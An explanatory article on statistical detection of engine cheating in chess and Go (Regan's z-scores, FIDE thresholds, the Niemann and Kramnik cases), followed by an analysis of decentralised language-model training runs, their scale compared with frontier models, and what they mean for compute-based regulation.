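An online player with a z-score of 4 is almost certainly cheating, but about a quarter of in-person players with that score would be innocent.

Assuming that every cheat reaches the score is too generous, because careful cheats use the engine less. Regan calibrated the scores so that a fixed share of honest players reaches each level, however careful the cheats are. He therefore seems wrong to argue that missed cheats hardly matter because a test that misses most of them would also flag fewer honest players. If only one cheat in ten reaches 5, the odds that an in-person player with that score is cheating drop from 350 to 1 to 35 to 1, a probability of about 97%.

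### FIDE's thresholds

FIDE's *Fair Play Regulations* (2024) set three levels:

- 5.00 for games in person
- 4.25 for online games
- 2.50 when there is other evidence against the player

FIDE has approved only Regan's method for calculating the score. A player who exceeds either of the first two levels is presumed to have cheated, and once FIDE opens a case, the player has to prove otherwise. The rules contain no guidance on how an honest player could do that.

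FIDE's standard of proof is "comfortable satisfaction". Its *Anti Cheating Regulations* (2018) place this between a balance of probabilities and proof beyond reasonable doubt. The phrase comes from the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS), which has not given it a number. Regan interprets it as 99% to 99.9% confidence. FIDE says its online threshold gives odds of about 1,000 to 1. That figure agrees with the table above but depends on the same generous assumption.

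Players enter notable events about 100,000 times a year. If FIDE tested every entry, an honest player would score above 5.00 about once every 35 years. Regan accepts that risk because real cases of cheating are much more frequent.

The lower level of 2.50 is enough when there is other evidence because such evidence applies to very few people. Hardly any honest player carries a phone during a game, so the chance that one of them also has a high score is tiny. Regan applies the same reasoning to a player who wore a heavy sweater in hot June weather and had a z-score of 3.29, which about one honest player in 2,000 reaches. If ten players a year dress like that, an innocent one would have such a score about once in 200 years. But if officials looked for ten equally rare oddities, they would accuse an innocent player about once in 20 years. Regan would ignore green sneakers because they have nothing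 to do with cheating.

Investigators can also mislead themselves by choosing which games to test. If a player seems to have cheated only in games 5 to 8 of a nine-game tournament, investigators who test just those games have in effect searched through 45 possible runs of consecutive games. A deviation with a one in 5,000 chance of occurring in any given run has about a one in 110 chance of occurring in at least one of the 45.

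### Carlsen and Niemann

In September 2022 Carlsen, then world champion, lost to the 19-year-old American grandmaster Hans Niemann at the Sinquefield Cup in St. Louis and withdrew from the tournament. Niemann admitted that he had cheated online when he was younger but denied ever cheating in person. Carlsen later said that Niemann had cheated more, and more recently, than he had publicly admitted.

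Regan's analysis did not find that Niemann had probably cheated in the game, according to *Computer move?*, an article by the economics consultancy Oxera. This clears him of heavy engine use but not of a single consultation. Suppose a top player makes 30 moves after the opening and normally matches the engine on 60% of them. The expected number of matches is 18, with a standard deviation of about 2.7. Taking two moves from an engine would raise the z-score by at most 0.7. Even matching the engine on all 30 moves would give a z-score of only 4.5, or about 4 after Regan's adjustment, short of FIDE's threshold.

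Testing more games adds evidence but creates other problems. Niemann played about 25 events a year, so an honest player with that schedule would have one with a z-score above 3.54 about once in 200 years. That would be rare for a player already under suspicion, but investigators who check hundreds of players will find such a result every year. During the pandemic, young players also kept improving while there were few tournaments to raise their ratings, so their honest games could look too good for their ratings. Regan spent much of that period estimating how fast young players had improved.

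In a 72-page report published in October 2022, Chess.com alleged that Niemann had probably cheated in more than 100 online games, but it found no direct evidence that he had cheated against Carlsen or in any other in-person game. Past online cheating makes cheating in person more plausible, but it doesn't show what happened in any particular game. Niemann sued Carlsen, Chess.com and others for $100 million. They settled in August 2023, and Chess.com let him play on the site again. FIDE's *AC Regulations 2022* (2022) already included the 5.00 threshold before the dispute.

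### Published and secret methods

Regan has published his model's equations but keeps the data files behind his results private. His model may be less sensitive than a neural network, but he accepts this because he can explain how it reaches its results.

Lichess publishes the source code of its server and of Irwin, a neural network for detecting engine use. Oxera was therefore wrong to assume that Lichess's methods were proprietary. Chess.com describes its system only in general terms. FIDE says its own playing site, FIDE Online Arena, also reserves the right to keep its analytical tools secret.

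People who favor keeping detection methods secret argue that cheats adapt to a test they understand. David Levine, a reader of Regan's 2013 article, predicted that many would aim just below any published threshold, but added that an unusual cluster of scores there would itself be evidence of cheating. Online sites also have information that outsiders lack, such as mouse clicks, the time spent on each move and whether the player switched to another window. A cheat who knew exactly which signals counted could fake them. Regan shows how to combine this information with evidence from the moves. If the two sources give independent z-scores of 3.5 each, the combined score is (3.5 + 3.5) / √2 = 4.95.

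The argument for openness is that outsiders cannot find the mistakes secret tests may make. Chess.com closes about 1.2 million accounts a year. If 99.5% of these decisions were right, a confidence level Regan considers about ideal, 6,000 honest players a year would still lose their accounts. Chess.com's true error rate may be higher or lower. Publishing the code only partly solves this problem, because measuring the tests' accuracy also requires a set of players known to be honest or cheating.

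Oxera describes a 2021 study by Patria and colleagues, who trained neural networks on 5,000 Lichess games. The networks were right on new games 52–57% of the time, hardly better than guessing. The researchers had to assume that players banned for cheating had used an engine on the moves in question, so many of the training examples may have been mislabeled.

Old games avoid this problem, since most players did not yet have access to good engines. Barnes and Hernandez-Castro examined 120,000 games from before 2005, and Oxera says Regan's method would have flagged at least 92 players. If each side of each game counted separately and scores were calibrated, fewer than one of the 240,000 performances should exceed 4.5. The study therefore probably used a looser test than the one Regan uses today, and it is better evidence against simply counting engine matches than against his full method.

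The former world champion Vladimir Kramnik publicly accused individual players of cheating, using a method he did not fully disclose. One of them was Daniel Naroditsky, an American grandmaster and popular teacher, who denied cheating. In his last livestream before his death in October 2025, Naroditsky said that if he did well, "people assume the worst of intentions" (Brown, 2026, *Chess federation suspends former world champion*).

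In July 2026 FIDE's Ethics and Disciplinary Commission banned Kramnik for two years, with the second year suspended, over his statements about Naroditsky, David Navara and others. FIDE reported that the commission could not assess his method because he had not fully disclosed it. The commission punished him for how he made the accusations, and dismissed the charges that he had been dishonest or had damaged FIDE's reputation. Kramnik called the verdict unlawful and appealed. The Russian news agency РИА Новости reported that the Court of Arbitration for Sport had scheduled the hearing for 4 December 2026 (*Стала известна дата слушаний в CAS по апелляции Крамника на решение FIDE*, 2026).

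### Go

Go players faced the same problem once engines surpassed them, but they had no tested model of how often players of each rank choose the same moves as an engine. In 2018 officials of an online European team championship ruled that an Italian player had used Leela, the Go engine Pascutto wrote before Leela Zero. Their main argument was that 98% of his moves between moves 50 and 150 of one game were among Leela's top three choices. He appealed, and a panel reversed the decision.

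The figure means that he played one of the engine's three moves on about 49 of his 50 turns in that part of the game. How suspicious this is depends on how often an honest player of his strength would choose one of those moves. If the normal rate is 80%, he would match at least 49 times in one game out of 5,200, but if it is 90%, he would do so in one game out of 30. The rate also varies from game to game, since a fight may leave only one sensible move at each turn, and any player would then agree with the engine. Similarity tests between chess engines had the same weakness in the Rybka dispute.

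## Can language models be trained the way Leela Zero was?

Leela Zero's volunteers used their home computers to generate games, which they uploaded, and a central machine trained the network on them. Several companies have since tried decentralised training, which is harder. They train large language models, the networks behind chatbots, on computers that have many owners and exchange data over the internet. This works, but it uses a different method from Leela Zero's, and the largest model trained this way so far took about a thousandth of the computing used for the biggest frontier models, the most capable models of their time.

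### Why finished games are easier to share

In pretraining, the main stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text. Computers take a batch of text, calculate how each weight should change to improve the predictions, apply the changes and repeat with the next batch. When many computers share the work, each handles part of the batch. They have to average their proposed changes before any can continue, because the next calculation starts from the new weights.

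Leela Zero's volunteers could generate games on separate machines without coordinating, because no game depended on another. In language model pretraining, the text already exists, so there are no games to hand out and training is nearly all of the work.

Training a language model this way would also mean sending far more data. DeepSeek-V3, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion weights. At four bytes each, a full set of changes to them is 2.7 terabytes, as much as 2.7 million Leela Zero game records. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that home connections uploading 60 megabits a second would take eight days to send one set of changes and receive another. DeepSeek updated the weights about 235,000 times, so at that rate the training would take 5,000 years.

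Volunteers also come and go, which did Leela Zero little harm. But standard software for training language models assumes a fixed group of machines, and if one disappears during an exchange, the whole job stops and restarts from the last saved copy. Interruptions are a problem even in a data centre. Avraham and colleagues note that Meta's Llama 3 run, on 16,384 GPUs, had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. A volunteer network would be interrupted more often, because someone leaves every few minutes.

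Memory is another obstacle. An ordinary graphics card could hold Leela Zero's whole network, but a model with 72 billion weights takes up 144 gigabytes at two bytes a weight, and training it needs several times more.

### Exchanging updates less often

One remedy is to let the participants train for longer between exchanges. In DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, each participant trains its own copy of the model for many steps on its own share of the text. The participants then average their total changes, and all continue from the same new weights. The researchers went up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality, which cuts communication 500-fold and would reduce the 5,000 years to ten.

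The participants' copies of the model drift apart while they train separately, so averaging them wastes some of the work. According to Epoch AI, going from one participant to eight lowers quality as much as cutting the computing by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, 10,000 participants would need six times as much computing as a data centre to match its quality. Nobody has tested this at close to that scale.

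The participants can also send less in each exchange. When Covenant AI trained Covenant-72B, Lidin and colleagues divided the weights into blocks of 4,096, and each participant sent only the 64 largest changes in each block. Each change took 2 bits, plus 12 bits for its position, so a block took 64 × 14 = 896 bits. Sending all the changes at full precision would have taken 4,096 × 32 = 131,072 bits, about 146 times as many.

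Each participant saved the changes it had not sent and added 95% of them to the next round's changes. Small changes in a consistent direction therefore accumulated until they were large enough to send. Participants sent only part of their changes, and only once every 30 training steps, which together cut communication by a factor of about 4,400.

In each round, Covenant-72B's participants spent 20 minutes computing and an average of 70 seconds exchanging updates, so the GPUs were computing about 94% of the time. An earlier run, Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1, spent 38 minutes computing and 8.3 minutes exchanging updates for a model a seventh as large. Lidin and colleagues give a download limit of 500 megabits a second for Covenant, which doesn't fit the 70-second average, because at that speed a participant would need about ten minutes to fetch 2-gigabyte updates from 19 others. Either the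 connections were much faster or the unit should be megabytes. Either way, they were faster than most home connections.

### Splitting the model between computers

Everyone who trains a full copy of a model needs hardware that can hold it. For Covenant-72B, each participant needed at least eight B200s, which are among Nvidia's most powerful data-centre GPUs. The alternative is to give each computer only some of the model's layers. Pluralis Research did this with Pluralis-8B, dividing its 8.6 billion weights into seven stages. A coordinating program sends a piece of text to a computer with the first stage, passes the result to a computer with the second, and so on to the end. It then sends the error signal back through the same computers, so that each can calculate changes to its own layers.

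This replaces one communication problem with another, because the computers now have to exchange intermediate results for every piece of text. Pluralis compressed these results about a hundredfold. The problem also gets easier as models grow. Doubling the width of the layers doubles the data passing between them but quadruples the calculation inside each one, so the computers spend relatively less time waiting for data.

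Several workers hold a copy of each stage, so training continues if one leaves. They keep their copies similar by averaging a small part of the weights every 20 steps, in the background. A new worker usually starts from an out-of-date saved copy. For 400 steps it only receives the averages, then for another 100 it does real work that doesn't count towards them, and after that it takes part fully. During the run, workers joined 669 times and left 607 times.

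### Reinforcement learning is closer to self-play

After pretraining, developers usually improve a language model by reinforcement learning. The model writes many answers to a question, a program scores them, and training makes the better answers more likely. Writing these answers is much like self-play, because each answer is independent of the others and each computer doing the work sends back only a short text. That computer's copy of the model can also be a few versions old, as Leela Zero could train on games from earlier networks.

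Prime Intellect made INTELLECT-2 by further training QwQ-32B, a 32-billion-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on answers written by more than 800 computers. It discarded any group of answers that all had the same score, since the model could learn nothing from comparing them. This left fewer answers to train on, so a larger share of the computing went into writing answers. Writing them took about four times as much computing as training did.

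Training a language model still resembles training Leela Zero only loosely. In Facebook's reproduction of AlphaZero, 250 GPUs played games for every GPU that trained the network. An INTELLECT-2 worker had to store a model of about 64 gigabytes, at two bytes a weight, and fetch new versions as training went on. Reinforcement learning on a language model also needs a pretrained model to start from, and someone else had made INTELLECT-2's. Prime Intellect did the reinforcement learning for its next and larger model, INTELLECT-3, in a centralised setting.

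### What the runs achieved

A simple formula gives the amount of computing in a pretraining run. For each token, the model uses each weight in one multiplication and one addition to make its prediction. Calculating the changes takes about twice as much again, which makes six operations per weight and token:

operations = 6 × weights × tokens

For Covenant-72B this is 6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion, or about 5 × 10^23. The table uses the same formula for the other runs:

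| Run | Weights | Tokens | Operations | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | Up to 14 at once, by invitation, with eight H100 GPUs each |
| Consilience (first run) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 3 × 10^23 | By invitation |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 5 × 10^23 | At least 70 in all, up to 20 a round |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3 × 10^22 | 330, mostly with consumer GPUs |
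| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 7 × 10^20 | 48 rented GPUs |

Volunteers had pooled computers to train language models before, on a smaller scale. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes a run that a community finished in 22 days on consumer hardware. A standard machine with eight V100 GPUs would have needed more than three months. The organisers admitted only people on an approved list and assumed these participants' calculations were correct.

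Lidin and colleagues compared Covenant-72B with two models of similar size from data centres, Llama 2 (Meta, 2023) and K2 (LLM360), and with INTELLECT-1. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

| Test | Covenant-72B | Llama 2 70B | K2 65B | INTELLECT-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 67.1 | 65.6 | 65.5 | 32.7 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 56.8 | 57.4 | 53.8 | 44.8 |
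| HellaSwag (how a text continues) | 80.6 | 84.3 | 82.9 | 70.3 |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 75.9 | 80.4 | 76.4 | 63.3 |

Covenant-72B was roughly as good as Llama 2 and used a little over half as much computing. This result doesn't mean decentralised training is efficient, because Covenant AI used newer, better-filtered text, and nobody trained the same model on the same text in a data centre.

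Pluralis trained Pluralis-8B for 40 days and compared the run with data-centre training. The run processed 63% as many tokens as a data-centre run would have with the same computing capacity, and its training error stayed close to that of a data-centre reference run. In smaller experiments, Avraham and colleagues found that training still worked when some computers were ten times as fast as others, but got worse when fewer than about 85% of the workers took part in the averaging.

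The largest model by number of weights is Orion-100B, which Macrocosmos started training in mid-2026 but stopped after two days because of the cost. Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, presents it as a demonstration that the system works. Macrocosmos split the model into 16 stages with three GPUs each, spread over five data centres in the United States. It compressed the results passed between stages from 140.6 megabytes to 2.2. While training, the system ran at about 65% of the speed of GPUs in one place. At that pace, reaching Covenant-72B's 1.1 trillion tokens would have taken nearly five years, so the run gives little evidence yet of how good a model this method would produce. Macrocosmos also controlled all the machines, and has yet to show that the method works at this size with strangers' computers.

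### How far behind the frontier

In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised training runs had used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 operations, about 1,000 times fewer than xAI's frontier model Grok 4. The largest decentralised run had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold a year for frontier models. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink fourfold a year and close in five to five and a half years. But Epoch AI did not expect decentralised training to catch up this decade, because it doubted that the networks could gather enough computing power.

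Growth seems to have slowed already. Another 20-fold increase would have meant a run of about 10^25 operations by the end of 2026. Covenant-72B, the largest run in the table, is no bigger than the top of Epoch AI's range for the year before. Larger runs may be under way, but none of the later ones described here comes close to 10^25 operations.

Frontier models turned out to need less computing than many people thought. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that most Claude models Anthropic released that year used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. A typical Claude model therefore used at most about 200 times as much computing as Covenant-72B, not 1,000 times.

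Most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models reportedly took less than 10²⁶ FLOPs to train, but that doesn't make it easier for decentralised projects to catch up. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). If so, more of the companies' lead comes from methods they keep secret. Leela Zero's developers could copy AlphaGo Zero from DeepMind's paper, but a group that wants to copy a 2026 Claude model has no such paper, and extra GPUs would not make up for it.

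Being a few hundred times slower is a bigger handicap in training language models than it was in chess. Leela Chess Zero's volunteers played games at about 1/400 of AlphaZero's rate, and they caught up with the best chess engines within about a year. AlphaZero had trained for only nine hours, which would take about five months at the volunteers' rate. Templar, the network behind Covenant-72B, was about 300 times slower than the largest data centres when Epoch AI measured it, so a data-centre run of 100 days would take it about 80 years. AlphaZero also stopped improving when DeepMind moved on, whereas frontier companies release stronger models several times a year.

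Distributed training networks could become much larger. Epoch AI estimates that the world has AI chips equivalent to 15.7 million H100s, and the largest data centre holds less than 2% of that capacity. It has also estimated that the leading AI companies together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power, though their share may grow. Much of the rest is presumably used for other work.

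Epoch AI used two earlier projects to estimate how much computing people would contribute. At its peak, folding@home, in which volunteers simulated proteins for medical research, was faster than the world's 500 largest supercomputers combined. At that speed, a 100-day run would reach about 2 × 10^25 operations, roughly the scale of GPT-4 and Llama 3. Bitcoin miners, who earn money for their computing, own about $30 billion worth of equipment. The same sum in AI chips would allow a run of about 3 × 10^27 operations. Epoch AI concluded that the largest networks could grow between 30 and 3,000 times, though the upper figure assumes that taking part in training pays as well as mining Bitcoin.

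### Scores, stakes and who is in charge

The chess and Go projects could manage with fairly informal rules. Everyone agreed that a better engine was one that won more games, and a faulty engine harmed nobody. Contributors trusted a few maintainers to make the decisions, and whoever ran the server could switch it off, as Pascutto eventually did.

During pretraining, language-model developers have an agreed score, the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. Covenant AI's validator relies on it, and Kaplan calls it an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. But the model still has to become a useful assistant, and no single score measures that. After further training, Covenant-72B followed instructions correctly in 64.7% of test cases, compared with 45.5% for K2's chat version. On school mathematics problems, K2's chat version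 did better, scoring 79.0% to Covenant-72B's 63.9%.

Testing a single improvement also takes much more computation than on Fishtest, because someone has to train a model with it. Macrocosmos therefore used a small model, with 1.5 billion weights, for the more than 700 experiments it ran between August 2025 and April 2026. The experiments used almost 15 trillion tokens, 13 times as many as Covenant-72B's whole training run. What works on a small model may not work on one 50 times larger, so the developers can't be as sure of a gain as Fishtest's contributors are.

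The stakes are higher than they were for Leela Zero, partly because Covenant AI pays its participants. When Macrocosmos opened a 15-billion-weight training run to everyone in June 2025, the system collapsed almost immediately, partly from overload and partly from deliberate attacks. The models themselves are probably not very dangerous, since better ones are free to download, but that would change if decentralised projects came close to the frontier.

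Companies, rather than groups of hobbyists, maintain all the larger runs. Outsiders supply the computing, and the company chooses the text, the model's design and the training settings. Covenant AI held the learning rate steady for 13,500 steps in the middle of its run because fewer people had taken part than expected and the training had to last longer. It later reduced the size of the combined updates when progress stalled. Pascutto made a similar kind of decision when Leela Zero stopped improving.

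The companies could also stop these runs. Pluralis-8B depended on Pluralis's own computers, and Avraham and colleagues write that the run "was not decentralized". Covenant-72B could not continue without its validator, and its participants exchanged updates through storage accounts at Cloudflare, an American internet company. Macrocosmos rented every GPU for Orion-100B and then stopped paying for them.

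But some of the developers want to give up this control. Pluralis is aiming for a protocol that can run without central orchestration, and Macrocosmos plans to let untrusted strangers contribute. Covenant AI hopes that open participation will become the normal way to train large models. If they succeed, a run could continue for as long as enough people wanted it to, even if its original developers objected.

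### The case for decentralised development

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argues for decentralised training as "a political technology" in issue 439 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, although his own company trains its models in large data centres. He writes that about five companies have enough computing power to train a frontier model, and that no university, government or independent group is doing so. Decentralised training would let such groups pool their computing power. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026), an academic survey, similarly presents collaborative systems as a way to open up language-model training.

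Brukhman (2026) makes the case in terms of competition. He argues in *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* that people who see only a contest between the United States and China overlook a third competitor. He heads CoinFund, a cryptocurrency investment firm, and several decentralised projects pay their participants in cryptocurrency.

Much depends on who can take part. Cruz points out that a Covenant participant had to rent or own GPUs that cost about $50 an hour, so "almost no one can join" an officially open run. Covenant-72B trained for about 5,500 rounds, which at its pace is 80 days without a break, so staying for the whole run would have cost one participant nearly $100,000. A full set of 16 GPUs for Orion costs $20 an hour, or $1.25 each. Cruz's company competes with Covenant AI, and his comparison leaves out speed. Covenant's eight newer GPUs can do more than three times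 as much work as Orion's sixteen, so they probably cost less for the same amount of training.

Pluralis-8B came closest to the volunteer projects in chess and Go, since most of its 330 contributors used consumer GPUs. But it used only about a twentieth as much computing as Covenant-72B. At present, people without data-centre hardware can join only the smaller runs. KataGo also gets most of its games from a few large contributors, though anyone with a decent graphics card can still add some.

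Supporters also say decentralised training avoids a single owner, but they disagree about what should replace one. Covenant AI published its model under the Apache licence, so anyone can use, change or sell it. Pluralis wants contributors to share in the income from a model they train together, so it is working on models that nobody can copy as a whole. Each computer holds only some of the layers, and *Unextractable Protocol Models* describes a way to stop anyone from collecting the rest.

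This would give people a reason to contribute besides goodwill. But the chess and Go programmers did the opposite. Stockfish's developers could learn from Leela's data, and hzy could build a stronger KataGo network from the volunteers' games, because neither needed permission. Outsiders could use an unextractable model only through the computer network that runs it.

Openness doesn't require decentralised training either. Marin, an open research project supported by the non-profit Open Athena, is publicly developing a model with 535 billion weights, of which it uses only 23 billion for any one token. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes a plan to train it on 18 trillion tokens by 1 December 2026. By the formula above, that is about 2.5 × 10^24 operations, five times as many as Covenant-72B used. Anyone can follow the training live, and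 the developers published a prediction of the final score in advance. Marin's weakness is that it depends on a single donor for its computing time, the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang and his wife Lori.

### The case against

The main worry is regulation, since governments increasingly decide which models to watch by how much computing went into them. The European Union's AI Act places extra requirements on models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that 103 to 306 models will exceed this limit by the end of 2028. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defends such limits as a first filter because regulators can measure computing early and fairly easily, then examine the models above the limit more closely.

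Anthropic described 10^26 operations as a starting point for regulation when it supported a California law, but since June 2026 it has proposed a stricter limit of 10^25. McCandlish said the higher figure could miss capable models.

The legal limit applies wherever the computers are, but it is easier to enforce when they are all in a few large buildings. Epoch AI points out that many proposals for monitoring AI assume that frontier models can only be trained in such places. In its view, decentralised training limits the reach of such rules to the extent that governments enforce them through data centres.

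In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) wrote that Anthropic's figures looked like very bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring large computing clusters. If a strong model needs fewer than 10^26 operations, someone might soon train one on computers that nobody is watching. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic had claimed fewer than 10^26 operations for most of its 2026 models, not all, and that the strongest might have needed more.

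Current runs are far below these limits. Covenant-72B used a twentieth of the EU's threshold, and Pluralis-8B's contributors would need about 42 years to reach it at the speed of their 40-day run. But the limits don't rise as the leading companies use more compute, so the networks could cross them without ever catching up. If the networks' runs grew 20-fold a year from Covenant-72B's level, they would reach 10^25 operations in about a year and 10^26 in less than two. At the slower pace of 2026, they would take much longer.

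Regulators would also have more ways to intervene than the word "decentralised" suggests. Any project that needs eight B200 GPUs from each participant depends on data-centre hardware, much of it rented. A government could order cloud companies to report or refuse customers who use their GPUs for such a run, and make the same demand of a storage provider such as Cloudflare. These measures would not work well against thousands of people with gaming computers, but networks of that kind are the furthest behind.

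Voluntary restraint is a separate problem. Kaplan was responding to a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that companies agree on limits to how far they lower their models' training loss. Each company would promise not to go past a limit until it was good enough at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. A company that runs a decentralised network could make the same promise as long as it can still stop the training, but nobody could keep that promise once the network no longer needs the company.

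Kaplan also notes that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Reinforcement learning is the stage volunteers can share most easily. A volunteer network that improved a published model the way INTELLECT-2's participants did would never face a limit on pretraining loss.
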